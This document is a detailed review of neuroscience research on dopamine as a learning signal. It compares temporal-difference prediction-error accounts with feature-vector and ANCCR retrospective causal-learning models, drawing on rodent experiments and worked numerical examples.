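None of these alternatives explains how dopamine neurons would compute a prediction error. A temporal-difference error depends on a change in value. *Minimal neural circuit elements for dopaminergic temporal difference learning* (Campbell, 2025) explains that the brain therefore needs something like the rate at which its estimate of value is changing, as well as the estimate itself.

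In *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the circuit that does this. Water activates many parts of the brain, so they replaced it with light that stimulated dopamine axons in the nucleus accumbens, and paired the light with an odour. Over time, D1 cells in the accumbens responded more to odours that predicted the stimulation, as they do in mice trained with water. Dopamine alone was enough to teach these cells a prediction, which is hard to reconcile with Bakhurin's view that dopamine has no role in learning.

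They then stimulated the D1 cells themselves, and dopamine neurons fired a burst before going quiet. The burst was unexpected because D1 cells inhibit their targets and connect directly to dopamine neurons. One explanation is that the D1 cells first silence other cells that were inhibiting the dopamine neurons.

A burst followed by a pause is a way of subtracting the recent past from the present. Suppose the D1 cells' activity represents value and goes 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0 over four moments. If the excitation has a weight of 0.9 and the delayed inhibition a weight of 1, the dopamine response to each change is:

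- when value rises: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0 = 0.72
- while value stays high: 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 = −0.08
- when value falls: 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8

This is the temporal-difference error with a discount factor of 0.9 and no reward. A reward of 0.8 at the last moment would cancel the dip, as an expected reward should. The balance of excitation and inhibition also sets the discount factor, so it might help explain why some animals are more impatient than others.

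Dopamine neurons in untrained mice responded in the same way to patterned input from D1 cells, so the circuit seems able to subtract before the animal has learned anything. This strengthens the textbook account, because an animal doesn't need an elaborate model of its situation to produce a prediction error if its wiring does the subtraction.

Outside scientists who spoke to Mesa were impressed but named several limits. Kauê Costa pointed out that the team tracked the mice's facial expressions rather than their choices, so it is not yet known whether the circuit guides decisions. The mice were also awake, and other brain regions could have contributed. Daw, who called the study beautiful, said it leaves open how the brain first assigns value to a reward and how different regions use the error. Vijay Namboodiri thinks the result does not rule out his own rival model, ANCCR, in which dopamine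 reflects causal links between events. Uchida does not claim that all reward learning depends on temporal-difference learning, or even on dopamine.

### Where the critic and the actor stand

The critic is the better supported half of the actor-critic mapping. Cells in the accumbens learn predictions from dopamine, and their output lets dopamine neurons compute the next error. Coddington's results give reason to doubt that mice learn behavior this way in simple conditioning, but they do not explain why the circuit subtracts the prediction. The loop also cannot serve the whole striatum, because the dopamine neurons that supply its tail receive little input from the ventral striatum.

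It is much less clear where the actor is, or what trains it. The usual candidate is the outer dorsal striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues found dopamine responses to reward there, in the part just in front of the tail. But dopamine signals related to movement are also prominent in the outer dorsal striatum, and Greenstreet and colleagues suspect that these are action errors too. *Spontaneous behaviour is structured by reinforcement without explicit reward*, a 2023 Nature paper by Markowitz and colleagues, reports that dopamine in this region followed the brief movements that mice string together without reward. Mice tended to use a movement more after a larger dopamine signal. When the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release during a chosen movement, only a fraction of the mice learned to perform it more often. Training an actor with reward errors would not require such signals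 in the absence of reward.

Greenstreet and colleagues propose a different division, in which reward errors train goal-directed behaviour in the inner dorsal striatum and action errors train habits in the outer part and the tail. Their evidence for the inner part is indirect. Stimulating dopamine in the ventral striatum, whether at the turn or at the water port, did not shift choices in the sound task, but it did shift them when mice could choose freely. An actor that learned from that signal should have favoured the stimulated side in both tasks, unless well-practised responses to the sounds had already taken over.

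There is also a theoretical reason to expect action errors wherever the basal ganglia learn what to do. The textbook actor learns from actions it selected itself. In a real brain, the motor cortex and other regions also choose actions, so the striatum has to learn from what the animal did, whichever region chose it. This is called off-policy learning. Jack Lindsey and Ashok Litwin-Kumar showed in 2022 that a dopamine signal carrying action errors would make such learning possible. In their scheme, one dopamine signal can combine reward and action errors, whereas Greenstreet's tail signal seems to contain only action errors.

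## Dopamine and learning about things other than value

Action errors concern what an animal does. Rats also learn that one sound follows another when neither has any consequence, and dopamine seems to be involved in that learning too.

The usual test is sensory preconditioning, which W. J. Brogden described in 1939. Researchers play a rat two neutral cues, A and then B, several times without food. Next they give food after B. Finally they play A alone, and the rat goes to the food port, although food has never followed A.

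A learner that stores only values cannot do this. In the first phase nothing has any value, so every temporal-difference error is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 and the learner changes nothing. In the second phase B's value climbs towards 1, but A never occurs, so its value stays at zero. A rat that heads for the food when A returns must have stored the fact that B follows A and combined it with what it learned later about B. Researchers call this model-based learning, whereas model-free learning leaves only a "cached" value. According to *Preconditioned cues have no value*, the value in model-based behaviour belongs to the later outcome, and the animal infers it when it meets the cue.

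The textbook account gives dopamine the model-free job. It should therefore have nothing to do while a rat listens to A and B.

### Making and breaking neutral links

In 2017 Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues tested this by combining preconditioning with blocking. Their rats first learned that one neutral cue, A, came before another, X. The researchers then presented A with a new cue, either C or D, and followed each pair with X. Since A already predicted X, the rats should have learned little about C or D. But on the trials with C, light excited dopamine neurons in the VTA for two seconds as X began. On the trials with D, the same light came two or three minutes after X. The researchers paired X with sugar pellets only after this training.

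In the final test, the 18 rats with light-sensitive dopamine neurons looked for food more often during C than during D. The 19 control rats looked equally rarely during both. So learning about neutral events also depends on a prediction error, since it can fail when the events are already predicted, and a dopamine burst can restore it.

The researchers then made some of the stimulated rats ill after they ate the pellets. These rats responded less to C than rats that ate the pellets and became ill about six hours apart. The rats apparently expected that particular food when they heard C, since the illness would not have changed a general value attached to C.

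As in Usypchuk's experiment, the stimulation lasted longer than a natural burst, and neutral cues excite dopamine neurons less than rewards do. A second experiment avoided this problem by silencing the neurons instead. Rats heard two pairs of neutral cues, and in one pair, light silenced the neurons for 2.5 seconds around the change from the first cue to the second. The 17 silenced rats later responded less to the first cue of that pair than to the first cue of the other pair, while 24 controls responded similarly to both. The effects are not large, and the comparisons between groups gave p-values of 0.049 and 0.037, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

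In *Dopamine D1 and D2 Receptors Are Important for Learning About Neutral-Valence Relationships*, Roughley, Marcus and Killcross (2021) followed the neutral pairings with a foot shock instead of food. Rats given a drug that blocked D1 or D2 receptors before the pairings later showed less fear of the cue that had never been paired with the shock. The association between neutral cues can therefore support fear as well as reward-seeking. However, because the drug acted throughout the session, the experiment can't show that a brief error signal drives the learning, which might only require some dopamine to be present.

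### Whether the cue gains value

Critics suggested that the stimulation had given C a hidden value, and that the apparent link to X was a side effect. If stimulation acts as a fixed error of 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, eight stimulated trials would raise C's value to 0.8, which should make C attractive in itself.

*Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, the 2020 follow-up, tested this with conditioned reinforcement, which measures whether a rat will press a lever just to turn a cue on. Sharpe and colleagues repeated the blocking design with eight stimulated rats and eight controls. Both groups pressed for X, which had been paired with food. Neither group pressed more for C than for D, but the stimulated rats again spent more time at the food port during C.

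Their next experiment tested the two explanations against each other. Preconditioning gets weaker if rats hear a pair of neutral cues too many times, perhaps because they start treating "B after A" as a different event from B alone. Dopamine stimulation during a normal amount of training should bring this weakening on early if dopamine strengthens the link between the cues, but should make rats respond more if dopamine adds value. After 12 pairings, the 14 control rats showed the usual preconditioning, but the 14 stimulated rats did not.

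The third experiment included food throughout. A sound led to food or to nothing depending on whether a light, X, had come on before it. The researchers stimulated the neurons when the sound followed X. Six stimulated rats learned to tell the trials apart faster than six controls. After 280 such trials, the stimulated rats still pressed no more for X than the controls.

Failing to find an effect in groups of six or eight rats is weak evidence, but the second experiment is stronger because stimulation reduced the response that value should have increased. The paper's title still claims too much, because the same rats would press a lever to get the stimulation itself. Other researchers have found that animals will work for a cue after many pairings with stimulation alone, and Campbell's mice learned to predict stimulation from an odour. Sharpe and colleagues regard the results as complementary.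 They think value appears when the stimulation lasts longer or is less closely tied to outside events. This describes when each kind of learning occurs, but not how the brain would switch between them.

### Dopamine while nothing is at stake

Stimulation experiments show what kinds of learning dopamine can cause. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) looked for the natural signal by measuring dopamine in the accumbens and inner dorsal striatum of 14 rats. The rats heard sound A then sound B, and sound C then sound D, 12 times each.

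At first every cue produced a burst of dopamine. These bursts shrank with repetition, as a response to novelty would, but those to B and D, which the preceding cues predicted, shrank faster and further. When food later followed B, dopamine at the same sites behaved like an ordinary reward prediction error, though less clearly in the dorsal striatum.

The researchers then reversed the order of the cues in five other rats. B and D now came first, so nothing predicted them, and the dopamine response to them returned immediately. In another six rats, they swapped the second cues, so that D followed A and B followed C. Both cues were familiar and still came second, but dopamine rose because each followed the wrong first cue. This rise took one to three seconds to develop, much longer than a normal burst.

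A defender of the value account could say that the rats, which had already learned to collect pellets in the same chamber, treated any sound as a hint of food. Novelty might also have a value of its own. Costa and colleagues reply that the response to A and C should then have grown during training, as the response to B did once food followed it. But a novelty value that wears off could hide that growth. The swap is a better answer, because D should have been worth about as much as B, so exchanging them should have produced no value error. This result most needs repeating, though, because it rests on six rats and a p-value of 0.047 for the change in response to B and D.

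In the final test, the control rats looked for food more during A than during C, but their dopamine responses to the two cues were similar. Earlier recordings of cell firing had found a larger response to A. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* interprets that earlier result as a reward prediction made without any direct pairing of cue and reward. On this reading, dopamine still signals reward prediction errors, but the prediction can draw on a model of the world. This can account for a larger response to A in the final test, after food has been introduced, but it doesn't explain why dopamine responds to an unexpected neutral sound before then.

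### A different flavour of the same worth

Rewards have features besides value, and an animal needs to know them. If a rat learns only that a cue leads to something good, it cannot adjust when it stops liking grape pellets but still likes banana ones.

Also in 2017, Yuji Takahashi, Schoenbaum and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in rats while changing either the amount of a reward or its flavour. The neurons responded to changes in amount as the textbook account predicts. They also fired more when the flavour changed but the value did not, a response known as an identity prediction error. Chunyun Chang and others in the same laboratory found that rats normally learn about a redundant cue if the flavour of the food changes when the cue appears. Silencing dopamine neurons when the flavour changed prevented this learning.

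*Dopaminergic responses to identity prediction errors depend differently on the orbitofrontal cortex*, a 2024 preprint, reports that the changes in firing are specific, which counts against explaining a burst at a new flavour as a signal of general surprise. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, used data from rats and people to argue that activity across many dopamine neurons carries information about what the error was. Brain imaging in people has also found a response in the VTA to errors about sensory features. The stronger this response was during learning, the stronger the new associations were in the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region just above the eyes. As with the scans of cocaine users, this is only indirect evidence about dopamine.

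A reward-based account could still explain the flavour results. *Reward Bases* proposes that the brain learns a separate value for each type of reward, each with its own prediction error, and adds the values together according to the animal's current needs. If a rat expects grape and gets banana, the grape error is −1 and the banana error is +1, so cells specialised for either flavour would respond even though the total is zero. The paper's test of this idea was preliminary and used a small set of recordings from one monkey. The model could also explain sudden changes in appetite like those of the salt-deprived rats, but it cannot easily explain errors about sounds that have never come with a reward.

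### A vector of errors

In 2018 Matthew Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed a more general theory. In it, dopamine signals a vector of errors, meaning a list of numbers with one entry for each feature of the world, and reward is one of the features. For a feature j, the error is:

δⱼ = fⱼ + γMⱼ(new) − Mⱼ(old)

Here fⱼ is the amount of the feature that has just appeared, and Mⱼ is the discounted amount of it that the animal expects to meet from a given state onwards. If the feature is reward, fⱼ is r, Mⱼ is V, and the equation is the ordinary temporal-difference error. The feature-specific model of Lee and colleagues also divides the error among cells, but in that model each cell's share is an error about reward.

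Suppose a cue has taught a rat to expect one grape pellet.

| What arrives | Reward error | Grape error | Banana error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grape pellet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two grape pellets | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| One banana pellet | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Nothing | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The textbook account predicts only reward. The theory's list of expected features is called the successor representation, which Dayan introduced in 1993. To find a cue's value, the animal multiplies the expected amount of each feature by that feature's current value and adds up the results. If grape pellets make the rat ill, every cue that predicts them loses value without further training.

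The banana pellet row shows a difficulty with assuming that a cell mixes all the errors equally. The −1 and +1 would cancel out, so the cell should not respond to a change of flavour. Gardner and colleagues give negative errors a quarter of the weight of positive ones, partly because dopamine neurons can raise their firing rate much further than they can lower it. The total is then 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, which corresponds to a burst.

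The theory also has trouble explaining a 2017 experiment in which rats became ill. The rats learned that C led to X before they learned that X led to food, so their stored expectations at C included X but not pellets. Making pellets unpleasant should therefore not have changed how they responded to C, but it did. Gardner and colleagues suggest that the brain rehearses past events offline, so that X comes to mind while the rat is learning that pellets cause illness. If so, rats tested very soon after the illness would have had less time to rehearse and should still respond to C. If the delay makes no difference, the rats are probably reasoning from a full model of the task.

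### Whether the theory can be wrong

If dopamine can signal an error about any feature, a theorist can explain almost any burst by naming a feature afterwards. For example, the theorist can say that cells responding to a sound signal errors about sound, and that cells ignoring it signal errors about something else. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows which neurons handle which features. In their simulations they add all the errors together, and they call this a provisional assumption.

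Other allowances add to the problem. The absence of an expected neutral cue should produce a dip, but the theory lets the dip appear as a pattern across many cells that might not be visible in any single cell. Costa and colleagues do not require errors to go in both directions. The theory also needs a special rule for stimulation. Light that excites the whole population should produce an error about food as well as about X, so C should have sent the rats to the food port during preconditioning. It didn't, so the model limits the artificial error to features that were recently present. This rule is also consistent with C's failure to gain value in 2020, but the modellers adopted it to fit the preconditioning behaviour.

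As with hidden states, the theory becomes testable once an experimenter fixes the feature in advance. An error about a sound must then fade as the sound becomes predictable and return when the prediction breaks, and learning about redundant cues must be blocked. The experiments with reversed and swapped cues could have contradicted the first two predictions, and Sharpe's blocking experiment could have contradicted the third. They are therefore better evidence than any single burst to a new sound or flavour. To restrain the theory further, Gershman and colleagues suggest deriving each generalisation from an analysis of the problem the brain has to solve.

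In 2026 Dudhabhate and Costa divided the evidence along similar lines. They think a temporal-difference model with several parallel value functions can explain the responses to reward identity, but not dopamine's role in learning without any reinforcement, which they count among the strongest challenges to the textbook account. Costa also led the 2025 recordings, and most of the other experiments here come from Schoenbaum's laboratory or people who worked with him, so more replication elsewhere would strengthen the case. Kutlu's group reported in 2022 that dopamine in the accumbens core mediates latent inhibition, in which animals are slower to learn about a cue they have already met many times without consequence. That supports a role for dopamine in learning without reward, but a salience signal could explain the result as well as a prediction error could.

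## The retrospective causal-learning model and the replies to it

The theory of a vector of errors widened what dopamine might predict, but in that theory the animal still predicts forwards, from a cue to whatever follows. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) propose instead that an animal that has just received a reward searches its memory for events that came before it more often than chance would explain. On this view, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning.

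One argument for learning by looking back is that the learner has less to keep track of. A mouse encounters many sights, sounds and smells in a day but only a few rewards. A forward learner has to keep a prediction for every one of those stimuli, which is close to the objection Cone and colleagues raised about chains of timing states. A backward learner can wait until something important happens and then check what preceded it. Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, developed the idea and tested it in the core of the nucleus accumbens because the evidence for reward prediction errors is strongest there.

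### From a memory trace to a dopamine signal

The model is called ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), for adjusted net contingency for causal relations. It starts with a memory trace of each event, which rises by 1 when the event happens and then fades exponentially. With a time constant of ten seconds, the trace of a tone is 0.74 after three seconds and 0.05 after thirty.

When a reward arrives, the animal updates B, its backward association between the tone and the reward:

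B ← (1 − α)B + αE

E is the tone's trace at that moment, and α is the learning rate. If every reward comes three seconds after a tone and α is 0.2, B rises from 0 to 0.15 after one reward and 0.27 after two, and eventually settles at 0.74.

A clock that ticks every second would also precede every reward, so the animal keeps a running average of each trace over all moments, rewarded or not, and subtracts it from B. The difference is the backward contingency, which is above zero only if the tone precedes rewards more often than expected by chance.

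To prepare for a reward, the animal needs to know whether one will follow the tone. Bayes' rule converts one probability into the other:

P(reward | tone) = P(tone | reward) × P(reward) / P(tone)

In the model, the animal computes a forward contingency by multiplying the backward contingency by how common rewards are relative to tones. The net contingency is a weighted average of the forward and backward contingencies, and simulations often weight them equally.

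The table illustrates this with invented counts, assuming that memory lasts exactly ten seconds and then vanishes. In one hour, ten tones sound, and a reward follows each of them three seconds later. All ten rewards have a tone in the preceding ten seconds, while the probability that a random moment does is 100/3,600, or about 0.03. The backward contingency is therefore 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. Tones and rewards are equally common, so the forward contingency is also 0.97. The other rows add either 30 rewards without a preceding tone or 30 tones without a reward.

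| What happens in the hour | Rewards preceded by a tone | Backward contingency | Forward contingency | Net contingency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tones, each rewarded | 10 of 10 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| The same, plus 30 free rewards | 10 of 40 | 0.22 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| The same as the top row, plus 30 unrewarded tones | 10 of 10 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.56 |

Free rewards and unrewarded tones lower the net contingency equally. But free rewards greatly weaken the backward association and leave the forward one nearly intact, while unrewarded tones do the reverse.

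The model then corrects for competing causes. Suppose a light always comes on two seconds before the tone. Both precede every reward, so both have a net contingency of about 0.97, but the light may be causing both the tone and the reward. In simplified form, the animal subtracts the light's contingency from the tone's, scaled by the strength of its memory trace of the light. With a trace of 0.82, the tone keeps 0.97 − 0.82 × 0.97 = 0.17. The same step produces blocking, because when a tone is added to a light that already explains the reward, the subtraction leaves the tone with little contingency.

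This adjusted figure, multiplied by the reward's value, is the predicted dopamine response to the tone. Once this response passes a threshold, the tone itself counts as a meaningful event, and the animal begins to look for its causes. Learning can then extend back from the reward to the tone and from the tone to the light, without a chain of brain states to fill the gaps between them.

In simulations, ANCCR reproduced dopamine bursts at surprising rewards, dips when expected rewards were missing, the effects of a reward's size and probability, and both blocking and unblocking. Jeong and colleagues concluded that earlier researchers had tested dopamine only where ANCCR and the reward prediction error account make the same predictions. They devised eleven tests in mice for which they expected the two theories to make opposite predictions.

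### Rewards that nothing announces

Eight mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, 12 seconds apart on average. Under the reward prediction error account, the dopamine response should shrink slightly as the mouse learns to expect sugar in this place, because the early drops are the most surprising. ANCCR predicts that the response will grow. In that model, the response to a reward depends on how far the trace of recent rewards, including the current one, exceeds its usual level, and a naive mouse has to build up both the trace and its usual level from nothing.

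In all eight mice, the dopamine response grew with experience and then levelled off at a high level. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not have to learn that sugar is good. The textbook account doesn't easily explain this growth, since no error should be larger than the one for a completely unexpected reward. Coddington and Dudman (2018) had also seen responses to reward rise early in conditioning. But ANCCR doesn't quite fit the pattern either. When the laboratory simulated later recordings, it had to add a fixed innate response to reward, because the first drop had already produced a sizeable response.

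The dopamine response was also larger after a longer wait, and this held for more than 800 rewards. Jeong argues that a prediction error should show the opposite pattern, because a reward that comes early is better than expected. However, dopamine nerve endings release less dopamine for a short while after a burst, which could produce the same correlation without any learning.

Several of the other tests are evidence against only some versions of temporal-difference (TD) learning. When the researchers lengthened the delay between a cue and its reward from three seconds to nine, the mice soon licked later, but their dopamine response to the cue did not change significantly. With a discount factor of 0.95 per second, the cue's value should have dropped from 0.86 to 0.63. With a factor of 0.99, it would have dropped only from 0.97 to 0.91, which would be difficult to detect in seven mice.

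In another test, a second cue sounded while the mouse was still waiting for the reward from the previous one. In Jeong's simulations of TD learning, the new cue restarts the clock, in effect postponing the reward, so dopamine should dip. Instead it rose, though less than at the previous cue. But a forward learner that keeps track of both pending rewards would also respond positively, because two expected rewards are worth more than one. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out every possible set of states, which they attribute to TD learning's "unlimited flexibility". Critics make the same complaint about explanations of dopamine ramps.

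### Whether the response moves backwards

The simplest form of TD learning predicts a bump of dopamine that moves from the reward towards the cue over many trials. ANCCR has no internal states during the delay for a bump to pass through, so it predicts only that the response at the cue will grow.

Ryunosuke Amo, Uchida, Mitsuko Watabe-Uchida and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine responses in mice shift gradually in time as the animals learn, much as the error does in the algorithm. Jeong and colleagues compared dopamine early and late in the delay in their own mice and found no such shift, only a growing response to the cue.

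Amo's result is the more informative of the two, provided other laboratories can reproduce it. As Cone and colleagues acknowledge, failing to find a bump does not refute TD learning. A real bump would be harder for ANCCR to explain, unless it came from something outside the model, such as mice becoming better at timing the reward.

Jeong's team trained mice with two cues in a row before the reward. TD learning implies that the dopamine response should grow at the later cue before it grows at the earlier one. In the mice, both responses grew together and separated only afterwards. ANCCR predicts this pattern because the later cue loses credit once the animal learns that the earlier cue causes the later one.

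In a further group, the researchers used light to suppress dopamine from the later cue until the reward on every trial. In their simulations, a TD learner never learned the task and developed a strong dip at the earlier cue. All the real mice learned it, and their dopamine rose at the earlier cue. A longer memory for recent states could help the textbook account, because the burst at the reward could then raise the value of the earlier cue directly. However, the suppression would count as a long negative error just after that cue, and the remaining burst would have to outweigh it.

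### Extra rewards that weaken a cue

If a tone is always followed by food, and food then starts to arrive at other times too, animals respond less to the tone. The tone is still always followed by food, but it no longer raises the chance of food by much. This is contingency degradation, which Robert Rescorla explored with shocks in the 1960s.

In one test, Jeong and colleagues added unannounced rewards between trials. The dopamine response to the cue fell faster than it did when they stopped rewarding the cue. They took this as evidence against TD learning, assuming that the learner considers only the period between a cue and its reward. But the response would also fall in a TD learner that values the time between trials, so a more precise test was needed to distinguish the models.

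In *Mesostriatal dopamine is sensitive to specific cue-reward contingencies*, Garr, Cheng and colleagues (2023; final version 2024) trained rats on two cues that each led to a different food, then also gave one of the foods without a cue. The rats' approach weakened only for the cue that led to that food. Plain value learning cannot produce this. If both cues have a value of 1 and the uncued food raises the value of waiting from 0 to 0.3, the prediction error at both cues should fall to 0.7.

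Dopamine activity also fell for the degraded cue and for the food that followed it. Garr and colleagues found that ANCCR could account for nearly all their results. The specific effect would also occur if the brain computed a separate error for each kind of reward, as in the theories that explain dopamine's response to a change of flavour. The result therefore rules out a single forward prediction of value but is consistent with several forward predictions.

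The most direct reply to ANCCR came from Qian, Burrell and colleagues at Harvard (2025). In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, they also gave mice extra rewards, but in one condition a different cue announced them. In the example with counts, turning on a light before each of the 30 extra rewards doesn't change the backward calculation. The tone still precedes only 10 of the 40 rewards, so its net contingency should fall to 0.56 either way. In the mice, unannounced rewards lowered both licking and the dopamine response to the original cue, whereas announced rewards left both unchanged.

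A forward learner responds differently to unannounced and announced rewards. Suppose the delay between cue and reward halves the value of a reward, so that the original cue is worth 0.5. Unannounced rewards can come at any moment, and say they raise the value of waiting to 0.3. Announced rewards are always one delay further off, so they raise it to only 0.15. The error at the cue is then 0.2 with unannounced rewards and 0.35 with announced ones. The model is right that the drop is smaller for announced rewards, but the mice showed no drop at all in that case. Qian and colleagues found that TD learning matched the data only when the time between trials was suitably divided into states. Recurrent networks trained on TD errors learned a similar representation of that time on their own. The commentary *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* takes this as evidence that dopamine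 follows errors computed from belief states.

Namboodiri's group replies that mice generalise between cues. If a mouse treats the light as half a tone, the tone has in effect preceded 10 + 15 = 25 of the 40 rewards, and its backward association falls much less. This is plausible, but it gives ANCCR some of the freedom that its supporters object to in TD learning. A fair test would use cues that are very hard to confuse, such as a smell and a flash. If ANCCR is right, announced rewards should then weaken the original cue about as much as unannounced ones do.

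The forward explanation is also incomplete, because it accounts for the dopamine more easily than for the licking. Free rewards lower the error at the cue but not the cue's value, so if licking follows value, mice should keep licking. Hennig and colleagues found that licking during contingency degradation followed the average dopamine response on each trial rather than the value in the model. They propose that dopamine also drives licking directly, which would explain this result but adds an assumption about how learning turns into action.

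Balsam, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Learning depends on the information conveyed by temporal relationships between events*, explain learning mainly by how much information a cue gives about when the reward will come, rather than by value or causes. Suppose rewards come every 60 seconds on average and a cue reduces the expected wait to three seconds. The ratio of the two intervals is 20, so the cue carries about 4.3 bits of information. If free rewards shorten the average interval to 15 seconds, the ratio falls to 5 and the cue carries only 2.3 bits. They report that dopamine release in the ventral striatum reflects this kind of information.

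### Unlearning that happens at the reward

In the table of counts, unrewarded tones left the backward association almost unchanged. If rewards stop altogether, nothing triggers an update, and the association stays the same. The animal stops responding only because rewards have become rare, so one or two new rewards should bring the response back. This fits the long-standing observation that animals relearn an extinguished association much faster than they first learned it. ANCCR implies that the way to erase such a memory is to give rewards without the cue.

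*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a preprint by Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), tests this. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each brought sugar water half the time. Some mice then heard only A, unrewarded, until they stopped licking. Others heard A unrewarded while B still brought sugar water half the time. Both groups then went through ordinary extinction of B, after which both tones were rewarded as before. Mice that had heard A alone relearned it within a few trials. Those that had also received rewards after B relearned A as slowly as they had originally learned it, and 40 per cent never relearned it.

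Silencing dopamine neurons for five seconds at each reward after B preserved the memory of A. The silencing did not affect the mice's drinking. Under the textbook account, A should lose its value through the dips in dopamine that occur when its own reward fails to come, and the researchers did not alter those dips.

A rival explanation is that mice infer which situation, or hidden state, they are in. When only A sounds and no reward comes, a mouse may infer that a new situation has begun and keep its old knowledge for later. When B is still rewarded, the mouse may think it is in the old situation and unlearn the link between A and reward. A 2007 model by Redish and colleagues works this way and reproduced the difference between the groups, but not the effect of the silencing.

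To separate the theories further, the team gave other mice five days of A alone without rewards, enough to stop the licking, then days of B alone with its rewards. These mice relearned A slowly and B quickly, although the memory of A should have survived if what matters is the situation the mouse infers while A goes unrewarded. In another group, free rewards in place of the B trials slowed relearning of both tones. The results come from the laboratory that built the model, and slow relearning may have other causes. For example, a mouse might attend less to A after days in which only B was rewarded. That explanation works less well for the mice given free rewards, since neither tone had an advantage.

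### Ten times the wait, ten times the learning

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that more pairings of cue and reward in an hour did not mean more learning. Most learning models predict that they should, because they treat the trial as the unit of experience. Thirsty mice heard a quarter-second tone and received sugar water one second after it ended. The gap between trials averaged 60 seconds for 19 mice and 600 seconds for another 19. In a daily session of about an hour, the 60-second mice had 50 pairings and the 600-second mice had six.

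Mice with 60-second gaps between pairings began to lick at the tone after 94 pairings on average, and mice with 600-second gaps after 8.8. Dopamine responses to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 pairings, respectively. The two groups took about the same total time. Mice with gaps of 30 and 300 seconds needed 176 and 17 pairings. Across this 20-fold range, lengthening the gap by some factor cut the number of pairings by about the same factor. Mice learning that a sound predicted a shock showed the same pattern when the interval between shocks tripled.

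ANCCR gives a reason. Bayes' rule combines the backward association with the general rates of tones and rewards, and all of these have to cover the same stretch of the past. The general rates update continually, by a small fraction α₀ in every time step dt. The backward association updates only at rewards, so each of its updates has to make up for the time since the last one. With an interval I between rewards, the learning rate at each reward has to be:

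α = 1 − (1 − α₀)^(I/dt)

For small rates this is about α₀ × I/dt, so an interval ten times as long gives nearly ten times the learning per reward. An α₀ of 0.00004 and a dt of 0.2 seconds best fitted the mouse data. The table compares how much of its final level the association reaches after an hour in this model and in a learner that gains the same fraction at every reward.

| Interval between rewards | Rewards in an hour | Learning per reward under the rule | Learned after an hour under the rule | Learned after an hour at a fixed rate of 0.012 |
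|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 60 | 0.012 | 51% | 51% |
| 600 seconds | 6 | 0.113 | 51% | 7% |

The columns agree because the share left to learn after n rewards, (1 − α)ⁿ, equals (1 − α₀) raised to the total time divided by dt, which doesn't depend on the number of rewards for a given total time.

Burke and colleagues tested other explanations for the effect. Mice given only six trials a day, 60 seconds apart, learned as slowly per pairing as the standard 60-second group, so the small number of daily trials does not explain it. Playing extra tones without reward about once a minute during the 600-second gaps did not slow learning. Giving two drops of chocolate milk in each gap slowed learning only slightly, from about 9 pairings to 12, even though the mice then received three times as many rewards in the same time. The rule therefore seems to apply to each kind of reward separately,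 with the mice partly confusing one sweet liquid with another.

To separate the interval between rewards from the interval between tones, they played tones 60 seconds apart and rewarded only half of them, so rewards came about two minutes apart. The mice that learned needed 45 rewards, close to the 44 that the rule predicts and half as many as mice rewarded after every tone had needed. This also counts against Balsam's kind of account, which predicts that the number of rewards needed should stay the same. Skipping half the rewards doubles both the average wait between rewards and the time spent in the cue per reward, so their ratio doesn't change.

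With an hour between rewards, the rule predicted that mice would learn within 1.3 pairings, but they needed 3.6. In one control, mice had six trials a minute apart and then stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes. If learning from each reward were proportional to the time since the last one, they should have learned a great deal from the first reward of the next day. But they learned no faster than mice trained with the ordinary 60-second interval, to within the precision of the experiment. The brain may use a typical interval that it has learned instead of the actual gap before each reward. ANCCR does not settle this, because Jeong and colleagues assumed in 2022 that animals set the timescale from what they know of the interval between rewards.

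Defenders of TD learning can answer that their theory describes the error and says little about the learning rate. Burke and colleagues tested this by giving a TD model a learning rate that grows with the interval between rewards. The model came close to matching the behaviour, though ANCCR still fitted better, and it did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. Burke and colleagues call the variable rate ad hoc because a TD learner updates at every moment, so nothing in the theory ties its learning rate to the time since the last reward. Defenders could also argue that the brain replays each pairing during the long gaps and so gets extra practice, but the distractor tones should have interfered with that. Replay may also favour rewarded events, in which case it would be a way of carrying out backward learning.

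### What each side grants

In The Transmitter's *Does a new theory of dopamine replace the classic model?*, one of the scientists behind the teleporting-mice experiments argues that it does not. The author points out that TD learning already works in both directions, because it stores forward predictions but uses an error at one moment to change the values of earlier states. Its low memory use helped TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program, reach human level on the slow computers of the time. According to the author, the real difference is in what the animal learns. A TD learner computes a value at every moment, whereas ANCCR mostly acts when a significant event occurs.

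The essay's main evidence against ANCCR is the teleport experiment, in which jumps away from the reward also lowered dopamine. Jeong and colleagues had claimed that their model reproduced these data, but when the essay's author ran their code, the simulated signals did not match. Dopamine also dips further when a reward with a 90 per cent chance fails to arrive than when one with a 10 per cent chance does, and according to the author ANCCR needs arbitrary assumptions to produce this.

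In Burke's partly rewarded mice, the dopamine response to the tone emerged after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip at the missing reward emerged only after about 107. The standard TD account predicts that the two develop together, because once a cue has a positive value, dopamine should dip whenever its reward fails to arrive. In ANCCR, a missing reward becomes an event only after the animal has learned that the cue causes the reward. The delay supports that part of the model, but it doesn't explain why the dips differ in size.

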